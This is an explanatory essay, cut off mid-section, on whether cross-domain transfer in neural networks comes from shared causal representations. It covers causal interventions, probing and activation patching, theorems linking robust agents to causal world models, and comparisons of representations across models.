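# Cross-Domain Transfer and Shared Causal Representations in Neural Networks

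## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Cross-domain transfer is a change in a neural network's performance in one domain caused by training in another. A domain is a family of tasks or data with its own subject matter or distribution, such as arithmetic, months of the year or computer code. Transfer is positive when performance improves and negative when it declines. One explanation of positive transfer is that the network has learned an internal representation of something common to both domains and uses that representation in each.

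Calendar questions make a small test case. A language model asked which month comes six months after August could reach February in several ways. It could treat August as 8, compute 6 + 8 = 14, and subtract 12 to get 2, which is February, reusing the addition it needs for ordinary sums. It could instead use a method it learned only for months. Language models are known to represent the months as points on a circle, and moving six steps round it from August leads to February without computing 14. Or the model could have memorised the answers. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with openly available weights, and found that it reuses ordinary addition.

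Correct answers alone could not have settled this, since all three methods produce the same answers. The finding also leaves open whether learning to add made the model better at problems about months, which would take a different experiment, on training, to test.

### Networks, activations and training

A neural network passes data through successive layers of connected nodes called neurons. The strength of each connection is called a weight, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). A neuron typically takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to get a number called its activation. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input, so anything the network encodes about the word "August" in a particular question must be in the activations.

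Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. Each layer then adds something to these vectors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

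Here $h_\ell$ denotes the vectors after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ denotes the vectors after that layer's attention output is added. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and often transforms or looks up information. The running total $h$ is called the residual stream. Because every component reads from this stream and adds to it, a researcher can overwrite part of it at one layer and see how the change affects later layers.

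A representation is the pattern of activity with which a network encodes something about its input. It is rarely confined to one neuron. Barez and colleagues explain that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers mostly look for directions in the space of activations instead. A mechanism is an organisation of representations and operations on them that produces a particular behaviour. A shared mechanism is one that a single network uses in more than one domain.

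Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large and varied body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset chosen for a specific purpose, such as worked answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the training procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of the result.

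Transfer is easier to study in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because researchers can confine those stages to one domain much more easily. Pre-training text mixes sums, calendars and code, so a model that is good at both months and addition has been trained on both.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, use the altitude $A$ and average temperature $T$ of weather stations as an example. Higher places are colder, by roughly one degree Celsius per hundred metres, and the graph is a single arrow, $A \rightarrow T$. Determining the arrow's direction takes an intervention, meaning a change imposed from outside, because the correlation alone does not reveal it. *Distinguishing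 cause from effect using observational data* (2014) describes an intervention on each variable. Raising the thermometer with a balloon lowers the reading, but heating the location does not change its altitude.

The notation $do(T := t)$ denotes an intervention that sets $T$ to $t$. Observing a low temperature is evidence that the station is high up, so $p(A \mid T = t)$ differs from $p(A)$, but artificially cooling the station is not evidence about its altitude, so $p(A \mid do(T := t)) = p(A)$. The intervention deletes the arrow into $T$ in the graph, because the temperature now depends on the cooling equipment instead of the altitude.

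What connects this to transfer is a second country. Suppose there is one dataset for Austria and another for Switzerland. The joint distribution of altitude and temperature factors in two ways:

$$p(A, T) = p(A)\,p(T \mid A) = p(T)\,p(A \mid T)$$

The Swiss stations sit at different altitudes, so $p(A)$ changes, but $p(T \mid A)$ may stay nearly the same because it reflects the physics by which altitude produces temperature. A learner that modelled the Austrian data as $p(A)\,p(T \mid A)$ can keep the second factor and relearn only the first, while one that used $p(T)\,p(A \mid T)$ generally has to revise both. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen contrast such stable mechanisms with patterns that hold only in the training data. For example, a vision system that has learned to associate cows with their usual surroundings may fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

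So there is good reason to expect that a network that learned the mechanism would transfer better. But the two factorisations do not guarantee that ordinary training makes networks learn it.

### Two senses of "causal"

The literature uses "causal" for two different properties of a representation, often without distinguishing them. A causal model of the world describes which variables influence which, in enough detail to predict what happens when one of them is changed from outside. For example, a network would have a small causal model if it encoded that altitude affects temperature and could predict how a change in altitude would change the temperature. A representation is causally used if altering it inside the network changes the output in the expected way. Such a representation can be about anything, including things that have no causal structure. *Causality is Key for Interpretability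 Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses both properties. Research on causal representation learning tries to recover the causal variables that generated the data, whereas a statement such as "this circuit computes the sum" concerns influence within the model.

A network can causally use a representation that is not a causal model of anything. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) discusses an example from earlier work, in which researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found one neuron whose activation tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when they held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The neuron clearly drives the output, but it represents only a state, the reviewer's mood, and contains no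 information about what influences that mood or what the mood influences. The same is true of the board representation in Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how altering this representation predictably alters the network's moves. This is strong evidence that the network uses the representation, but a board position is also a state.

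Li and colleagues also describe the converse, a network whose activations fall into two parts, with the world model in one part and the later layers using only the other, so the output never depends on the world model. Real cases are less clear-cut. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight language models questions about fictional worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input, on ordinary causal questions and then applied it unchanged to the fictional ones. In every model, the probe recovered the answer supported by the evidence in the prompt at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own Yes or No answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time.

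Ding and Zhang then tested whether the models used the information the probe had detected. In Qwen2.5-7B, pushing the activations along the relevant direction produced no detectable change in the answers. Erasing that direction, however, removed about 96% of the difference between the model's next-token probabilities for an ordinary causal question and for the same question with cause and effect swapped. So the representation has some effect on the output but does not determine the answer. It also encodes only which side of a single relation is the cause and which is the effect, which is much less than a causal model of the world.

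The probe showed that the information was decodable, meaning that a separately trained classifier could read it from the network's activity, whether or not the network used it. Several recent experiments measure how much decodability and use can differ. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe that reads truth from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split those activations into thousands of features. Removing a set of features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the model's True or False answer on 13% to 27% of statements. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a wider gap in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model has a decodable representation of how uncertain its next token is, but steering that representation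 across a range of 0.93 nats (a unit of uncertainty) changed the actual uncertainty by only 0.04 nats in chat contexts. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) attributes part of the reason probes mislead to chance, because in a finite sample even a direction that the network ignores will correlate slightly with the quantity of interest.

The standard way to test whether a network uses a representation is to intervene on its activity. In activation patching, a researcher replaces part of a network's activity on one input with its activity on another. In an example from Feucht and colleagues, the network receives "two months after April", to which the answer is June. The researcher takes the part of the activations thought to carry the starting month and replaces it with the same part from a run on "six months after October". If that part carries the starting month and the network uses it, the output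 should become December, two months after October. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such patches after which the network gives the answer that a proposed causal model predicts. This causal model describes the network's computation (starting month and offset determine the answer) and is easy to confuse with a causal model of the world.

Accurate output cannot replace any of these tests. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports a transformer that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly, yet how it extrapolated depended little on the masses, relative velocities and relative positions that matter in Newton's mechanics. Kepler's geometric description also predicts orbits well but, unlike Newton's laws, is of no use for problems other than trajectories. In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), transformers that saw only a short stretch of the past learned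 the force-based description, while those that saw a long stretch learned the geometric one. The difference matters greatly for transfer, but a test of orbit prediction alone might never reveal it.

### The parts of the claim

The idea that shared representations explain transfer bundles together four statements, each of which could be true while others are false:

- Different networks represent the same things alike.
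- One network uses the same mechanism in several domains.
- Training in one domain improves performance in another.
- The shared mechanism is the reason for that improvement.

Likeness between networks is the easiest to study. Researchers feed the same inputs to two networks and compare the activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines one common measure as the extent to which a linear transformation can turn one set of representations into the other and back. Such comparisons provide evidence about whether data and training push different networks towards the same solution, and therefore about whether a finding about one model is likely to hold for another. They do not provide direct evidence of reuse, because two networks could place the months on identical circles without either network using the circle, or anything else it has learned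 about months, for addition.

Testing whether one network reuses a mechanism across domains requires interventions. One method is to patch activity from "6+8=" into a question about months and check whether the output becomes February. Another is to remove a set of neurons and see in which domains performance drops. Both methods are applied after training, so they can establish a shared mechanism for the inputs tested but can't show which training produced it.

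Transfer is also a causal claim, about the effect of changing the training data. A clean experiment trains one copy of a model with data from the source domain and another without it, then tests both on the target domain. Pre-training experiments can report the result as the amount of target data saved. Post-training experiments fine-tune a model, or apply reinforcement learning, in one domain and test it in others. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) defines transferability as the ability to gain knowledge from a source task and reuse it to lower the error on a target task, where either the task or the distribution of inputs differs. This definition covers both a change of photographic style and a change from code to law, so readers need to know how different the two domains were to interpret a report of transfer.

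Even a large, well-controlled gain can have more than one explanation. Training on mathematics might improve a model's answers about law because both draw on a common mechanism for deduction. It might also have taught the model to write out more steps or to use the answer format the test expects. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to manipulate the mechanism and measure transfer together, for example by disabling the addition neurons during training on sums and checking whether the benefit on questions about months disappears. A correlation between the amount of sharing and the amount of transfer is weaker evidence, since both might grow with model size. Joshi and colleagues describe a ladder of three kinds of question: what goes with what, what happens under an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence for one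 rung does not support claims on the rung above. The claim "This model is good at law because it trained on code" belongs on the top rung. Nobody can observe the same model without its training on code, so the closest available comparison is with retrained copies.

The theory of domain adaptation bears on the related inference that a network contains a causal model of the world if it succeeds after its environment changes.

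A claim of predictability would add a fifth statement, that knowing about transfer lets someone say in advance what a future model will be able to do. The other four statements could all hold for addition and months without helping anyone forecast the skills of a model ten times larger. The relevant evidence is a forecast made before the result is known and compared with a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend. Correlations between benchmark scores across models are also relevant, because they help estimate one score from the others. They are poor evidence of a shared mechanism, since a developer who trains a larger model on more data of every kind may raise all the scores at once. Prediction can work without a shared mechanism, just as temperature can indicate a weather station's altitude as long as nobody heats or cools the station. But a forecast based on correlated scores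 could similarly fail once developers change how they train models.

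## Theory: when adapting to new domains requires a causal model

Austrian and Swiss weather stations stand at different altitudes, but air cools with height in much the same way in both countries. Two assumptions turn this observation into a general prediction about transfer. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, call the first the principle of independent causal mechanisms. It holds that the process behind the data consists of separate modules that neither influence nor inform one another. For variables $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the joint distribution then factors as

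$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the direct causes of $x_i$ (its parents in the causal graph) and each factor is one mechanism. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) distinguishes two senses of independence here. Intervening on one mechanism leaves the others as they were, so moving the stations uphill does not change the physics of air. And knowing one mechanism provides no information about another, so a full list of station altitudes would not help anyone work out how fast air cools with height.

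The second assumption, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, is that when a distribution changes, usually only a few of these factors have changed. Schölkopf and colleagues present it as a consequence of the first assumption. A learner that stores the factors separately then has to relearn only those few, and *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) gives this as a main argument for the efficiency of causal modelling. If the hypothesis holds, a learner with the right causal model should need fewer examples from a new domain.

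Both are unproven assumptions about the world, and they depend on describing it in suitable variables. For example, dimming a lamp changes one variable in a description of a room but nearly every pixel in a photograph of it. A network that starts from pixels or text has to find the variables before it can separate the mechanisms, and Schölkopf and colleagues regard finding them as a central open problem.

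### Testing whether causal models adapt faster

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, tested the prediction in a very simple setting. They generated data from two variables, $A$ and $B$, each with ten possible values, where $A$ causes $B$. They then built two models of the data. One stored $p(A)$ and $p(B \mid A)$, matching the true causal direction, and the other stored $p(B)$ and $p(A \mid B)$. After training on plenty of data, the two models predicted new data from the same distribution equally well. The researchers then changed $p(A)$, kept $p(B \mid A)$ the same, and continued training both models on data from the new distribution, one example at a time.

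The causal model adapted faster in the median of 10,000 runs (100 training distributions, each with 100 changed versions). The gap was widest in the first 10 to 20 examples and closed as data accumulated, because either model can represent the new distribution given enough examples.

Parameter counts roughly explain the gap. A distribution over ten values has 9 free parameters, and a conditional table has ten rows of 9. The causal model has to re-estimate only the 9 parameters of $p(A)$, because its table for $p(B \mid A)$ is still correct and the new data do not change it on average. But a change in $p(A)$ alters both $p(B)$ and $p(A \mid B)$, so the other model has to re-estimate all 99 parameters. With $N$ values, the counts are $N-1$ and $N^2-1$. Bengio and colleagues also used speed of adaptation as a training signal for discovering which variable is the cause.

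*An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2020) showed that the counting argument is incomplete. Standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure used to train both models, depend on how far the parameters have to move, not on how many there are. When the cause changes, distance and counting lead to the same conclusion, because for variables with $K$ values, the squared distance is at least $K$ times larger for the model with the wrong direction. But when the effect changes, in the version the paper studied, it becomes independent of the cause. Both models then have to relearn their whole conditional table, and either model's parameters may have to move further.

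In their simulations with 20-valued variables, the model with the wrong causal direction adapted faster to changes in the effect when they drew the distributions as Bengio and colleagues had. Averaged over an equal mix of changes to cause and effect, the causal model still adapted faster. That way of drawing distributions also tends to make the effect's distribution flatter than the cause's, so the direction can be inferred from this difference alone. With a second scheme that removes this asymmetry, the causal model had only a slight advantage for changes to the cause, and neither model adapted reliably faster to changes to the effect. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) likewise found that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other structured models, though they did largely confine their updates to the modules that had changed.

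So a causal factorisation saves data mainly when the cause has changed and examples are scarce. The researchers also built the factorisation into the two-variable experiments by hand, whereas a network trained in the ordinary way would have to learn it.

### Why observational data are not enough

Ordinary data may not contain the information needed to find the causal model. For example, suppose two thirds of the plants in a greenhouse stand under a lamp ($Z = 1$). Of the plants under a lamp, 90% flower ($X = 1$), compared with 60% of the others, so 80% flower overall. The light causes the difference, so the graph is $Z \rightarrow X$.

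In a second greenhouse, 80% of the plants flower with or without a lamp. The gardener likes to show off the flowers, so he hangs lamps over three quarters of the flowering plants and one third of the others. The graph is $X \rightarrow Z$. In both greenhouses, 60% of all plants have a lamp and flowers, 20% have flowers only, 6.7% have a lamp only and 13.3% have neither, so even records of a million plants from each would not show a difference. But hanging a lamp over every plant would raise flowering to 90% in the first greenhouse and leave it at 80% in the second.

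The direction of the arrow is therefore not identifiable from these records, however many we collect from this one distribution. This is why the two models of Bengio and colleagues performed equally well until the distribution changed. With more variables, the pattern of statistical independences rules out some graphs, but it generally leaves a class of graphs that fit the data equally well. Choosing one graph from that class requires interventions or extra assumptions, such as assumptions about the form of the function that links cause to effect.

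Data from several domains can help identify the causal direction even when nobody knows what changed between them. Suppose lamps and flowering both become more common the next year, while the flowering rates with and without a lamp stay at 90% and 60%. If $Z \rightarrow X$, only one mechanism has changed, whereas if $X \rightarrow Z$, both the flowering rate and the gardener's habits must have changed in just the right proportion to keep those two rates fixed. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis favours the first explanation but cannot exclude the second.

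### The theorems of Richens and Everitt

This suggests that a causal model is useful for adapting to new domains, but not that it is necessary. Earlier work on transportability, the theory of when causal conclusions carry over between populations, established what causal knowledge a learner needs if all its assumptions take the form of causal graphs. But neural networks rely on many other biases, which might be enough for them to adapt in practice. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) therefore made no assumptions about how the agent works or how it was trained, and asked what its behaviour alone implies.

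In their setting, the environment is a set of variables $C$ connected by a causal graph, with a conditional probability table for each variable given its parents. The agent observes some of the variables (possibly none), makes one decision $D$, and receives a utility $U$ that depends on the decision and on some of the variables. Its policy is the rule that takes it from what it observes to a decision. Richens and Everitt make two main assumptions:

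- The decision does not influence any environment variable that affects the utility. They call such tasks unmediated. Classifying images is one, and steering a robot is not.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment. Otherwise one fixed policy would be best everywhere, and the agent could adapt without knowing anything.

A new domain is the same environment after a shift. The basic shifts are local interventions, which replace the value $v$ of a variable with $f(v)$, where $f$ may not consult any other variable. Examples are fixing a variable at a constant, adding 3 to it, or swapping 0 and 1. Because $f$ looks at one variable only, it is possible to define these shifts without knowing the graph, so the assumptions do not smuggle in the conclusion. A mixture of local interventions applies intervention $\sigma_1$ with probability $q_1$, $\sigma_2$ with probability $q_2$,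 and so on. Hiding some of the agent's inputs also counts as a shift. The agent learns which shift has occurred and chooses a policy $\pi_\sigma$ for it. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy $\pi^*_\sigma$ for that domain:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]$$

The first theorem concerns an agent with zero regret under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all environments, its policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that influence the utility, directly or indirectly. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases that have probability zero if the environment's parameters come from any smooth distribution. One such case is a variable that changes only the variance of the utility and never its average, so it never matters to the decision.

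The second theorem allows regret of up to $\delta$ in every domain. The policies then determine an approximate model $P'$ that satisfies

$$|P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)| \le \gamma(\delta)$$

for every variable, where $\gamma(0) = 0$ and $\gamma$ grows linearly while $\delta$ is small. The recovered graph contains no false arrows, but it may lack arrows whose effect is too weak to distinguish from the error.

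The third theorem is the converse. Given the exact causal model, including all common causes, one can work out an optimal policy for any utility function over its variables and for a wider class of shifts. If the probabilities in the model are off by at most a small $\epsilon$, the regret grows linearly in $\epsilon$. Together, the theorems imply that an approximate causal model is both necessary and sufficient for low regret under all these shifts.

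### Reading a causal model off an agent's guesses

The greenhouse is enough to show how the proof works. Let $X$ be 1 with probability $p$, and let an agent that cannot see the plant earn 1 for guessing $X$ correctly and 0 otherwise. The shift is a mixture: with probability $m$ the plant is left alone, and otherwise someone nips off its buds, which sets $X$ to 0. The plant now flowers with probability $mp$. Guessing "flowers" therefore earns $mp$ on average, guessing "no flowers" earns $1 - mp$, and an optimal agent switches from one guess to the other at

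$$m = \frac{1}{2p}$$

An observer who raises $m$ gradually from 0 and sees the guess change at 0.625 can conclude that $p = 1/(2 \times 0.625) = 0.8$. The agent has only ever given yes-or-no guesses, yet the point at which they change reveals a probability. (If $p$ is below one half, the guess never changes, and the observer has to use a shift that makes plants flower instead.)

If the agent is allowed a regret of up to 0.1, it may switch anywhere between $m = 0.5625$ and $m = 0.6875$ when $p = 0.8$, because the two guesses differ in value by $|2mp - 1|$. An observer who assumed the agent was optimal and estimated $p$ as $1/(2m)$ would get a value between 0.73 and 0.89. An observer who knows the regret bound and sees a switch at $m = 0.625$ can conclude that $p$ lies between 0.72 and 0.88. In general, if the regret bound is $\delta$, a switch at $m$ means that $p$ lies between $(1-\delta)/(2m)$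 and $(1+\delta)/(2m)$. The width of this interval grows linearly with $\delta$, as in the second theorem.

To detect the arrow, the observer repeats the procedure with the lamps fixed. In the first greenhouse, with every lamp on, plants flower 90% of the time and an optimal agent switches at $m = 0.556$. With every lamp off, plants flower 60% of the time and the agent switches at 0.833. Since the switching point changes, $Z$ influences $X$. In the second greenhouse, where the lamps do nothing, the agent switches at 0.625 either way. An agent that adapts well therefore behaves differently in the two greenhouses, even though their records are identical.

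Regret limits which arrows the observer can detect. With a regret bound of 0.1, a switch at 0.556 implies a flowering rate between 0.81 and 0.99, and a switch at 0.833 implies a rate between 0.54 and 0.66. These intervals do not overlap, so the observer can be certain that the arrow exists. If the true rates were 0.83 and 0.78, the intervals would overlap and the observer would have to leave the arrow out.

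An observer can also infer from the agent's guesses how common lamps are, though the agent isn't rewarded for knowing this. If $r$ is the share of plants with a lamp, then $0.8 = 0.9r + 0.6(1-r)$, so $r$ is two thirds. The general proof works the same way, starting with the variables that directly affect the utility and moving back to their causes, then to the causes of those. Errors can grow along the way. Even if the observer knew the 90% and 60% exactly, knowing only that the overall rate was between 0.72 and 0.88 would place $r$ between 0.40 and 0.93, because the calculation divides by the lamp's effect, which is only 0.3.

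Richens and Everitt tried such a procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden binary variables. Even when the agent's regret could be as high as 30% of the difference in value between the two decisions, they recovered the correct graph about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing the direction.

### How far the theorems reach

These results require the agent to do well under all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment variables, including variables it never observes. That is the main reason they don't show that a network which performs well in a new domain must have a causal model. Suppose researchers had tested an agent only on nipped buds. It would switch at 0.625 in either greenhouse, so its success would provide no evidence about the arrow between lamps and flowers. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts still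 implies some causal knowledge, though less complete, which seems right. But how much it implies depends on which shifts the agent has handled, and a benchmark with one new test set covers very few.

Richens and Everitt make a good case for another assumption that looks just as restrictive, that the agent knows which shift has occurred. An agent that copes without this information could also receive it and ignore it, so the harder task of acting without it requires any knowledge that the easier task requires. This argument covers only agents that meet the regret bound without being told the shift, and sometimes no agent could. For example, someone who cannot see the plants and does not know whether most of them have lost their buds has no guess that works in both cases.

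The theorems also leave open where the agent's information comes from. If the agent retrains in every new domain, its policies reflect both the source and target data, and the causal model may be identifiable only from the two combined. The claim that the agent has already *learned* the model applies to adaptation without retraining, where the theorems do limit transfer. Suppose someone switches off every lamp and nips the buds of a quarter of the plants. In the first greenhouse 45% of the plants will flower, and in the second 60%, so the right guess differs. A learner that has seen only the ordinary records cannot determine which guess is right, whatever its architecture. Richens and Everitt describe such transfer problems as containing a hidden problem of causal discovery.

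I find this negative use of the theorems the more convincing one.

If the training data do not identify the relevant causal arrows, a network cannot achieve low regret under all these shifts, whatever its internal structure.

The positive use of the theorems supports few conclusions about representations. The proof shows that the agent's policies and a causal model contain the same information, so anyone who has one can work out the other. A long table of the best decision for each shift would meet this condition, although nothing in it resembles a graph. The theorems do not imply that a network has an internal variable for the lamps, that a probe could find one in a particular layer, or that later layers use it.

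They also don't show that two domains share anything inside the network. All their domains are versions of one environment, with the same variables and the same utility, and Richens and Everitt set aside shifts that change either. Moving from sums to questions about months changes the subject matter. A network could have a perfect causal model of each of two such domains and keep the two models entirely separate.

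### New goals instead of new domains

Agents often face new goals in a familiar environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for this case, and this time the agent's actions do affect the environment. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and a fixed probability $p$, for each combination, that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate is $\delta$ if its chance of success is always at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat{p}$ of each transition probability $p$, with

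$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.25 when $n = 10$ and 0.02 when $n = 1000$. The length of the goals affects the bound more than the agent's reliability does. At $n = 1000$, the probability can be recovered to within 0.07 even from the policy of an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate.

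The proof relies on goals that force a choice. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes one family of such goals, in which the agent's first action commits it to one of two outcomes: in $n$ attempts, action $a$ in state $s$ will lead to $s'$ at most $k$ times, or more than $k$ times. As $k$ rises, a competent agent switches from the second outcome to the first when $k$ is near the number of successes it should expect, so the value of $k$ at the switch, divided by $n$, estimates the transition probability. The threshold $k$ plays the same role as the share of nipped plants in the greenhouse. This method requires sequences of sub-goals. Richens and colleagues proved that no method can recover the transition probabilities from the choices of an optimal agent with only immediate goals, because those choices place no bounds on them.

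They also tested the method on agents that broke its assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound useless. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents mastered longer goals.

A transition model contains less information than a causal graph. If a state consists of two variables that change together, such as lamp and flowers recorded at the same moment, the transition probabilities are generally compatible with a causal arrow in either direction. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing which direction is right, as long as nobody changes the environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new domains requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Success on many different tasks is therefore weaker evidence of a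 causal model than success after many different changes to the environment. Richens and colleagues also say they proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

### Weaker assumptions, and what an agent must remember

Real agents have uneven abilities, sometimes act at random and rarely see everything. Nayebi relaxed the earlier assumptions to allow for all three, requiring only low *average* regret over a specified family of tests. Nayebi treats each test as a bet between two outcomes. Suppose the better side wins 80% of the time. An agent that picks the wrong side with probability $w$ wins with probability $0.8 - 0.6w$, so its regret as a share of the best possible result is $0.75w$. If that regret is 3%, it picks the wrong side only 4% of the time. An agent with low regret must therefore get most of the clear-cut bets right, while bets close to a coin flip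 reveal almost nothing.

When the agent observes the full state, this is enough to recover the transition probabilities approximately, on average. If choosing an action amounts to intervening, the recovered model also covers the effects of actions. It does not cover counterfactuals. For example, knowing how often plants flower with and without a lamp is not enough to determine whether a particular plant that flowered under a lamp would have flowered without one. Nayebi proved that even perfect performance on these tests does not, in general, determine the answers to such questions.

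When an agent sees only part of the state, an observer can learn less from its even-money bets. Nayebi constructed pairs of environments that have different probabilities but always the same best bet, so an observer can't tell from the bets which environment the agent is in. Recovering the probabilities requires bets at a range of known odds.

An agent that only partly observes its environment may also need memory. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, an agent that remembers them identically must do badly on at least one. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to agents that aren't told which domain they are in and whose actions affect the environment. They proved that if two domains require different actions in the same state, and any good policy is likely to reach that state, then a near-optimal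 agent's memory there must differ between the domains. They note that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) had already extended the 2024 theorem to decisions that affect the environment, but with the domain known.

The test was a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork. In one domain the "up" and "down" controls work normally, and in the other they are swapped. An agent without memory reached the correct end 19% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from picking an arm at random. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. When the agents first reached the fork, they had no evidence about the controls, and a probe of their internal activity identified the domain no better than chance. After the agents with memory had tried an arm and come back, the probe was right at least 97% of the time.

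This experiment bears more directly on a network's internals than the earlier theorems do. The fork looks the same in both domains, so an agent can act differently there only by using some difference in its memory, though not necessarily the direction that the probe reads. However, one bit recording whether the controls are swapped is enough, and of the agents that had to infer the domain, the best simply received its last few observations and actions as input. To show that memory contains a model of the local dynamics, Yamin and colleagues had to add the assumption that the memory is sufficient to predict the value of each action for a rich set of further goals. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows how an agent that already has a causal model can plan in an unknown domain by tracking the probability of each combination of state and domain.

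Two further results of Nayebi bear directly on shared representations. One concerns tests that fall into separate blocks, much like domains. To achieve low regret on them, an agent must keep in memory the distinctions that matter within each block. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but the agent could use either one mechanism for all the blocks or a separate mechanism for each.

The other result concerns two different agents. If both have vanishing regret on the same tests, and neither remembers any distinction that the tests do not require, then their memories are the same up to relabelling, so the state of one determines the state of the other. This would be a reason to expect different networks to represent things alike, but language models probably fail the second condition by remembering far more than their tasks require. Experiments with truth and uncertainty probes found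 that they carry plenty of decodable information that barely affects their output. The theorem does not constrain this extra information, and only comparisons between actual networks can show how much it differs.

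## Comparisons between networks: do different models learn the same representations?

Nayebi's theorem applies only to agents that remember nothing unnecessary, so it does not settle whether actual language models represent things alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different training data and objectives, and even different kinds of input such as text and images, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In the hypothesis, images and captions are the shadows, and the models come to represent the events that cast them.

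Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models' representations to become more alike as the models become more capable. First, each task a model must perform rules out some representations, so general models have less room to differ than specialised ones. Second, if a best representation exists, two large networks are more likely to be able to express it, while two small ones may learn different approximations. Third, deep networks tend to find simple fits to the data, and this tendency is stronger in larger networks, which further narrows the range of solutions.

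Their evidence fits the prediction. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more visual tasks had representations more like one another's than the weak models did. The researchers then gave vision models images from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more similar its representations were to those of the vision models. But these are correlations across models, and better models also tend to be larger and trained on more data.

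The "statistical model of reality" in the hypothesis is a joint distribution over events in the world, which contains less information than a causal model. The two greenhouses had the same joint distribution, so networks that converged on it completely might still fail to predict the effect of hanging more lamps.

### Two measures of similarity

Comparing two networks neuron by neuron makes little sense, because neurons with the same index need not correspond and the networks may have different numbers of neurons. Researchers therefore compare how each network relates the inputs to one another. They feed the same $m$ inputs to both networks and build an $m \times m$ matrix $K$ for each, where $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the activation vectors for inputs $i$ and $j$. When one network takes images and the other takes text, an image and its caption count as the same input.

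Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole tables. The first step is to centre each table so that every row and column averages zero, which gives $\bar K_A$ and $\bar K_B$. The next is to multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the sizes of the tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} (\bar K_A)_{ij} (\bar K_B)_{ij}}{\|\bar K_A\|\,\|\bar K_B\|}$$

where $\|\bar K\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional. It is a global measure, since pairs of inputs that are far apart count as well as pairs that are close.

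Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) is a local measure. For each input $i$, one lists the $k$ inputs closest to it in each network, $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, and counts how many appear on both lists:

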